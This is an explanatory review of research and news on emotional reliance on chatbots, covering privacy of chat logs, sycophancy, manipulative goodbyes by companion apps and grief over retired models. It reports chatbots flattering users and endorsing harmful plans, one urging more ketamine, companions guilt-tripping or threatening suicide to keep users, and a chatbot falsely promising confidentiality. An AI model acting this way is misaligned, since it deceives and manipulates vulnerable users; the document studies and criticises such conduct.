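The Reddit posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model to prioritise quotations about dependence, so the collection probably contains much more trouble than teenagers' ordinary use does. Whether perceived reciprocity leads to attachment remains untested.

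### Trust in competence, goodwill and confidentiality

Someone who keeps confiding in a chatbot may be trusting it to give sound advice, to have her interests at heart and to keep her secrets. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

A good record on the same kind of question, checked against something other than the user's impression, would justify trust in a chatbot's *competence*. Familiarity can raise this trust without such a check. In the DeepMind trial, people rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, whether or not it had information about them. Some may have tried its advice and liked the result, but five days is little time to judge advice about a marriage. Recall may raise trust slightly further. After the last session, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more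 of its impossible ones. This result is exploratory and doesn't show that they had become gullible. The risk of misplaced trust is greater when a recalled detail looks like expertise. For example, a chatbot may correctly name a user's antidepressant but be wrong about which painkillers are safe to take with it.

Trust in the product's *goodwill* is harder to justify, because a company can make its product sound kind whatever its intentions. Better evidence would be how the product behaves when the user's interests conflict with the company's, such as whether it encourages a lonely user to accept a dinner invitation that will end the session. But expressions of concern or need can create this trust without such evidence. One Reddit poster described a character that acted upset when the user announced a long absence. A user could easily mistake this for affection, though it serves the company's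 interest in keeping users online.

Trust in an AI's *confidentiality* would require limits on who can read the conversations, short retention periods, deletion that reaches every copy, and legal protection against forced disclosure. A friendly manner provides none of these, but several people interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said that an AI's friendliness, attentiveness or casual tone made them disclose more than they usually would. They were more cautious with general-purpose assistants, and one described ChatGPT as a "very intelligent box". The absence of a human listener can also make people disclose more, but it protects them only from embarrassment, because the company still has the conversation.

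### Who can read what users disclose

A company may examine conversations on its own initiative. In June 2025, OpenAI identified and banned a ChatGPT account for violent content. In February 2026, the person linked to that account killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California, and the company asked the court to seal the shooter's chat logs, citing, among other grounds, the Stored Communications Act, which limits service providers' disclosure of users' communications. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a US federal judge ruled that OpenAI could not keep the logs secret.

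Courts can order the release of ordinary chatbot conversations as well as a mass killer's records, which few people would object to opening. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 criminal and civil cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. That is very few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, though journalists probably missed some cases. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the newspaper's warning that opponents in civil litigation can seek this data too. For example, if a mother tells a chatbot that she can't cope with her children, her husband's lawyer might want the message in a custody dispute.

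People can misjudge how private their conversations with an AI are, even when they have good reason to be careful. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. Attorney–client privilege would normally have protected the conversation if he had discussed his defence only with his lawyer.

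In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot compel a licensed psychotherapist to reveal confidential communications with a patient. Therapists also have a professional duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence for breaching it. Many states require or allow therapists to warn others about a patient's serious threat, but clients can learn about such exceptions in advance. AI companies largely decide for themselves when to contact the police. *“AI한테만 말했는데”…챗봇과 은밀한 대화, 민·형사 재판 증거로 쓰인다* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제, describes their criteria as inconsistent. It contrasts a report about a planned killing in Florida with the lack of action before a mass shooting in Canada.

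American medical privacy law rarely protects what people tell a chatbot. HIPAA, the main federal law on health records, applies to health plans, clearinghouses and providers that bill for care, but not to most consumer apps (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). If someone described a panic attack to both a clinic and a chatbot, HIPAA would protect only the clinic's record. If another company buys the chatbot's maker, it may also acquire the conversations.

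### Visible memory, plain warnings and honest replies

Designers can give users a more accurate sense of their privacy by showing them what the product has stored. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people easily find and remove personal information they have shared, since they may later regret sharing it. Namvarpour and colleagues would also let users correct and export memories, and would have the system record why it kept each one. Some people interviewed about companion apps already delete conversations to shape what the AI "knows" about them.

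But a delete button can mislead users, because removing a memory may stop the chatbot from mentioning it while the company keeps the original conversation. One interviewee was sure that the provider kept a copy. Conversely, a Reddit poster who meant only to hide a conversation later found most of their older chats missing. Products should therefore have separate controls for what the chatbot can recall and what the company retains, and give a date by which deleted material will be gone.

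A plain statement about data would cover who can read a conversation, how long the company keeps it and when a court could order its release. Its timing matters as much as its wording. Few people can know at sign-up what they will later confide, but a legal warning during a panic attack could silence someone who has nobody else to talk to. A better time may be when the product first saves something sensitive, such as a diagnosis. It could then show the user a short notice of what it stored and how to remove it. Hwang and colleagues suggest similar reminders, after emotionally intense exchanges, that the companion is not human, though they acknowledge that these may weaken an intimacy that users value.

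Developers can also train chatbots not to make unsupported claims about having feelings or experiences. A chatbot can say "That sounds frightening" without implying anything about itself. "I went through the same thing" is false, and a user who believes "I missed you" is trusting in an affection that nobody can verify. Namvarpour and colleagues would also rule out jealousy, neediness and distress when a user leaves. Honesty alone would justify the change, but its effect on attachment may be modest. In Hwang's survey, the companion's apparent ability to think, plan and remember predicted the sense of friendship more consistently than how human it seemed, and a chatbot that claims no feelings still appears to have those abilities.

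### The case for continuity

A chatbot that forgets can also burden its users. A woman recovering from an assault should not have to describe it again every time she wants help getting to sleep. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which a chatbot's accumulated memory provided context for effective health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits. One of Sumida's students called the chatbot's recall "a springboard for conversations to expand".

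The DeepMind trial found no such benefit, since people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose about as fast without memory as with it. But the researchers set a new topic each day, and someone discussing boundaries on Wednesday may not need the chatbot to remember Tuesday's conversation about affection. A trial like this probably understates how useful memory is to someone managing one long-term problem, such as bipolar disorder or caring for a parent with dementia.

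Memory can be useful without being complete. A product could store what its help depends on, such as a diagnosis or the coping methods a user has already tried, and ask before keeping anything else. It could then avoid suggesting breathing exercises to someone whose panic they make worse, without holding a record of everything that person has confided.

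## How constant agreement misplaces trust

When a chatbot tells a user that she was right in a quarrel, it seems to be on her side and, because it shares her conclusion, to have good judgement. Both impressions give her a reason to trust it. But a chatbot that agreed with nearly everyone would make the same impressions, so its agreement is not evidence of competence or goodwill.

A distressed person may not have the energy to question a flattering reply that someone choosing a holiday could dismiss. An angry person gives only one side of the story, and the chatbot can't ask the other side. A person who is losing touch with reality needs somebody to doubt what they say, and may stop talking to the people who would.

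### Comforting someone without agreeing

In an invented exchange, a man writes to a chatbot, "My brother skipped Dad's memorial. He never loved him, and tonight I'm telling his kids so." The chatbot could reply, "Of course you're furious. He never loved your dad, and his kids deserve to know." Or it could reply, "Of course you're furious. You needed him there. I can't tell why he stayed away, though. Could you ask him before you talk to his kids?"

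Both replies validate the man's feeling, which he knows better than anyone. The first also endorses a belief about his brother that he bases on one absence, and a plan he can't undo tomorrow.

Saying nothing about the belief may not be enough. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit agreement. If a chatbot only comforted the man, he might think it shared his opinion of his brother.

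### How models learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, the part of post-training that relies on people's ratings. Raters often prefer a well-written reply that agrees with the user, even when the reply is wrong. If they choose agreeable replies slightly more often than the quality of those replies justifies, the model learns to agree more, including on subjects that no rater saw.

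*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Before a model trains on preferences, it usually learns to follow instructions by imitating example replies. After this earlier stage, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

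The models seem to have learned much of their flattery from the example replies. On a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, their scores rose from 41–53% before training on the examples to roughly 75–84% afterwards. But their scores fell at the same stage on a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. Developers who want less sycophancy should therefore check their example replies as well as their ratings. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, though, and training on approval may affect a large commercial model differently, especially if the approval comes from its own users.

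### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

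In post-training, OpenAI scores replies using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Its first explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

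This account is compatible with the results from the small models. If the main reward signal was holding sycophancy in check, the model must already have had the tendency, and users' approval helped bring it out. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, which can itself make users like the model. OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to the process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first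 post about the rollback, it also promised to revise its training techniques and the model's standing instructions.

### Agreement in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured how readily 11 models from several companies, including GPT-4o, took the user's side. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, counting only replies that took a clear position.

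The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on Reddit and read a single reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much a supportive reply or chatbot, compared with a critical one, changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

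| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about 10%. People who had talked to the supportive chatbot were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions, and they trusted it more. Agreement affected people's judgement of the conflict to the same extent when the tone was friendlier and when they believed a human had written the reply. A label saying "this is an AI" would therefore probably give little protection.

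The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one, so part of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. In a follow-up with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This study didn't measure willingness to apologise, but it suggests that Cheng's team might have found smaller effects with a neutral comparison. Cheng's team also measured intentions, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised.

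Repeated agreement may also make people less satisfied with their relationships. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers linked this narrow gap to the lower satisfaction. Users may start to find it hard work to talk to friends who question their side of a story.

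Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence that sycophantic advice can still help. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

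Conlon and Schwardmann argue that a biased adviser still passes on useful information, and that users learn to discount the flattery. A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less, but it still did not push them further apart than having no AI. Less frequent AI users also moved less from their initial leaning.

Quarrels are harder for a chatbot to advise on than investments. The chatbot can know most of what matters about a portfolio, but often only the other person in a quarrel could supply the facts it lacks. The user also has more pride at stake in a quarrel.

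### Warm models and sad users

Warmth can make a model more prone to constant agreement, as the steering experiments by Kirk and colleagues suggested. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then retrained the models on the new versions.

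The researchers tested the models before and after this training on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training increased wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. They then added personal details or mistaken beliefs to the questions:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
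|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger did not significantly change the gap, so the danger of agreeing with an angry user seems to come more from hearing only one side of a quarrel than from the anger.

Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When three of the models were trained on cold versions of the same replies, their accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

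Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suspect that the models learned from human writing to soften hard truths, as people do to protect a relationship, especially with a struggling friend. They did not test this explanation. Their questions were also somewhat artificial, since few people say they are sad and then ask for the capital of France, but someone might well mention feeling hopeless while asking whether she can stop taking her tablets. All five models are now old. A developer could also try to train a model to be both warm and accurate.

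### How a delusion could grow

Agreement could do the most damage when a user begins to believe something false and frightening. In the proposed feedback loop, the user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot supports it. This makes the user more confident, so they state the suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot supports that too.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish beliefs through long chatbot conversations, and press reports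 linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the loop could trap even someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user starts out unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state the claim she finds more probable. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

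The user thinks the chatbot is impartial, so each report in favour of the false claim changes the odds she gives it:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4) = old odds × 1.5

If she starts at even odds and receives twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, her odds in favour of the claim rise to about 130 to 1. This exceeds 99% confidence, the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral. An impartial chatbot rarely produces such an imbalance by chance. With a sycophantic chatbot, the more she believes the false claim, the more likely she is to state it again and receive more support for it.

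The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were measurably more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

Banning false statements reduced the spirals but didn't stop them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. At least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the false claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so it can report such evidence that often, compared with 40% of the time for an impartial chatbot. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and his delusion still grew. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes another mathematical model, in which sycophantic feedback strengthens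 a user's existing belief once it passes a critical threshold.

These simulations show that the loop can occur even when the user is neither stupid nor ill. They can't show how often it happens, because the researchers chose the input numbers and the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. A real user might also hear from other people, such as a sister who phones to ask why he has stopped sleeping.

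Case reports are better evidence of what happened in a particular conversation. A transcript can show that the chatbot endorsed a belief and that the user then became surer of it, but usually not whether the endorsement was the cause. Someone at the start of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night because he is already ill, and drugs such as ketamine can affect perception on their own. The 300 cases also don't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because many people never report what happened to them, and some of those who did might have become deluded anyway.

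### How current models score

Simple sycophancy tests have become too easy for many models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several kinds of probe, such as whether a model retracts an answer when the user objects. In 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method, the sycophancy rate was 0%. The samples were small, but a test can't show which model is safest for a distressed user if nearly all the scores are perfect.

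Sycophancy is easier to find in ordinary advice. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the AI in the study's main experiment, which had favoured the user's side. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to examine about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer, and they pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

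The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations based on the ways people push back. In a stress test, each model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may be prone to some of the same sycophancy it was grading.

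Scores also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. ELEPHANT, a widely used test of social sycophancy that Yang's team included, counts emotional validation. A chatbot that said "Of course you're furious" could therefore be marked down even if it went on to question the plan. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test for longer conversations, is designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy.

### Whether pushback drives people away

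A person who has finally told somebody about a problem may hear disagreement as another rejection, and if she closes the app, she may have nobody else to tell. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, many of whom couldn't afford or find a therapist. One said he felt judged by real people even when they weren't judging him, but not by the chatbot. A chatbot that argued with him could make him feel judged too. But participants also reported that one-sided validation had distorted their thinking, and some kept using the chatbot despite knowing this.

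In a post about its Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic reported stress-testing whether they could change course in older conversations that may have become sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back, did so appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic said Haiku's pushback could "feel excessive to the user" and that it had reduced this tendency in Opus.

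Other evidence suggests that most people can tolerate disagreement. In their three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that questioned their views and offered counterarguments. These participants were not significantly more likely to drop out than the rest, and their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of participants with a sycophantic chatbot. However, participants received a bonus for finishing, unlike people who use chatbots at home. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so more agreement doesn't always please users.

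None of these experiments recruited people in acute distress, the group the objection is about. With them, the safest approach is probably for the AI to disagree only about beliefs and plans that could do harm, and to make clear that it isn't disputing the feeling itself. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

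## How these relationships end

A relationship with a chatbot can end because the user leaves, or because the company changes or closes the service. Some companion apps reply to a user's goodbye in ways that keep the person talking. Users have almost no say in the company's decisions, and some have grieved over them as they would over a death.

### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of chats and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave and gives the app time for one more reply.

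The researchers audited those replies in six companion apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said they were leaving. Two of the researchers judged 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

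The manipulative replies used six tactics. The chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, claimed that being abandoned hurt it, pressed for an answer, carried on as if the user had not said goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. About a third used the first tactic, with lines such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. The share of replies that were coercive in the ordinary sense was therefore well below 37.4%.

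The audit can't show that the companies planned any of this. Language models learn from fiction full of jealous lovers, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. But the result for Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

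| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, and the average message counts show an increase of nearly 16 times. These multiples are large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

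The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while the other replies also made some people angry enough to write back and object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra chatting. In a replication with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye (about 68 versus 51 out of 100), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm offered to come back after 8 pm.

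Companies might avoid the cruder tactics because they annoy customers. But the hint that made users curious kept them longest, and they were no more inclined to quit over it than over a neutral goodbye, so a company would lose little by using it. Recognising the trick may help users, since HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people who perceived an intent to manipulate.

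The participants were new to the chatbot and said goodbye at a time the experimenters chose. Regular users might resist more firmly if they have to get up for work, or give in more often if they have nobody else to talk to. The experiments also don't show whether an extra minute per conversation adds up to heavier use over several months.

### Companions that ask for care

Guilt explained none of the extra chatting in the experiment, but people feel little obligation to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI as young adults, most of whom also shared chat excerpts. Six had used general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

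One man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. A woman repeatedly swore to her companion on an app that she loved it, but it kept asking whether she meant it. She came to think it might need company more than she did.

Affection could also depend on the user's effort. One woman's AI boyfriend "blocked" her when they quarrelled, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. This is the study's most direct link between a companion's behaviour and a company's income, though it doesn't show that anyone designed the quarrels to make money.

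In the most alarming case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person but was frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards. A user had created the companion, based on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the company may never have seen it. But only the company could have prevented every character on the platform from making such a threat.

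Chen and Hiniker use the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* for designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Some replies are hard to classify. When a Replika user said that she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then added that she would always have it. That could be reassurance or a way to keep her using the app. Because the study relied on excerpts that 16 volunteers chose to share, it shows that these patterns occur but not how often.

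Users can also feel responsible for a chatbot that doesn't plead with them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Human friendships often fade when somebody moves away or gets busy, but a chatbot stays available, so its user may have to decide to end the relationship and take the blame for it.

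### Deleting the account

Users who decide to leave for good may face an emotional appeal when they delete their accounts. Character.AI's account-deletion page warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). This was a standard message on the company's own page, unlike a clingy goodbye that a chatbot might produce without anyone at the company intending it. People should know that deleting an account also deletes their chats, but the company could have told them that without mentioning love.

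Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 23% described relapse and 19% described withdrawal, meaning distress at not being able to use the chatbot. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and some researchers doubt that there is enough evidence of harm to call it one. Shen's team searched for posts about addiction, so these percentages don't describe ordinary users. The posts are more useful for showing what people found hard to leave. The researchers classified 125 entries as escapist role-play, 86 as attachment to a companion and 13 as endless question-and-answer sessions. Many of these people were therefore trying to give up a fictional world, and they would still have been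 tempted to start another story if one character had said goodbye more politely.

Different things seemed to help people cut down on chatbot use, depending on what had drawn them in. UBC's summary, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, reports that people attached to a chatbot found building relationships offline most helpful. Others cut down by writing, drawing or playing games. These are users' own impressions, and people who recover may be more willing to post about it.

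### When the company changes or closes the service

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and users described their companions as "cold" or "lobotomized". The companions still had the same names, which made the loss harder to define. Months later, another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Some of its users held digital funerals, and others tried to recreate their companions on a different service.

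Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about losing an AI companion in five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% concerned a companion that had changed, disappeared or been given up. Grief was most intense among users who saw their companion as most human. Users who thought a change might be reversible often got stuck trying to repair the companion. A shutdown at least ends that uncertainty, but after an update a user can spend weeks rewriting prompts in the hope of getting the old personality back.

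Losing a general-purpose assistant can cause the same grief. On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai concludes that removing users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. Many paying users objected less to the arrival of GPT-5 than to losing the right to choose. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people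 who join a campaign probably feel more strongly than the average ChatGPT user. The study therefore shows why some users protested, but not how many other users were grieving.

GPT-4o's return was temporary. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes this as the end of access through the API, which outside developers use to build products on a model. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the size of a protest is a poor guide to whether a company should keep a model, because people might defend the most harmful model most strongly.

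### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also fail and sell the relationships along with its other assets. Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, a procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision.

Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The coalition did not object to a sale yet but reserved the right to. That month, 39 states and the District of Columbia also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard sale contract the company filed on 5 November included none of them. The judge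 had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the rules for the sale, so the final sale order was one of the few places left to impose conditions.

The coalition then grew to 41 states and the District of Columbia and opposed the sale of user data on the proposed terms. Maryland's attorney general urged the court to change the terms of the auction (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The attorneys general said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They also said the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

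Chatbots may have promised some users that their conversations would stay private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones argues that the court should pause the company's bankruptcy sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data.

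The auction went ahead. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models. The buyer was less than three weeks old, and the judge had required the company to reveal who was behind it, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. Accounts of the price differ because they count different things:

- The company's post, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration".
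- The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) counts only the cash.

If both figures are right, the buyer is offering at least $7 million in a non-cash form that the company's post doesn't identify. Neither figure includes a separate $20 million from Disney for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

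The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer. Adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data would not move. This would partly address the states' concern about children, provided the company knows which accounts belong to children. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still have her conversations transferred.

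As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

For an adult attached to a character, the transfer would preserve what Soulmate's users lost, but it would also give a new owner everything that person had confided. A buyer could reduce this conflict by asking each user whether to move, download or delete their history. The buyer would still need a rule for people who never answer. Deleting their chats would protect their privacy, but someone who missed an email could lose a companion.

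### Why an easy exit doesn't prevent grief

A manipulative goodbye can work on users who have no attachment to the AI. In the replication by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint kept people talking just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. Grief does require attachment, but users can feel it even when nothing stops them from leaving, as people did when they missed GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A company could therefore remove every reply that pressures users to stay and still hurt many of them with its next update.

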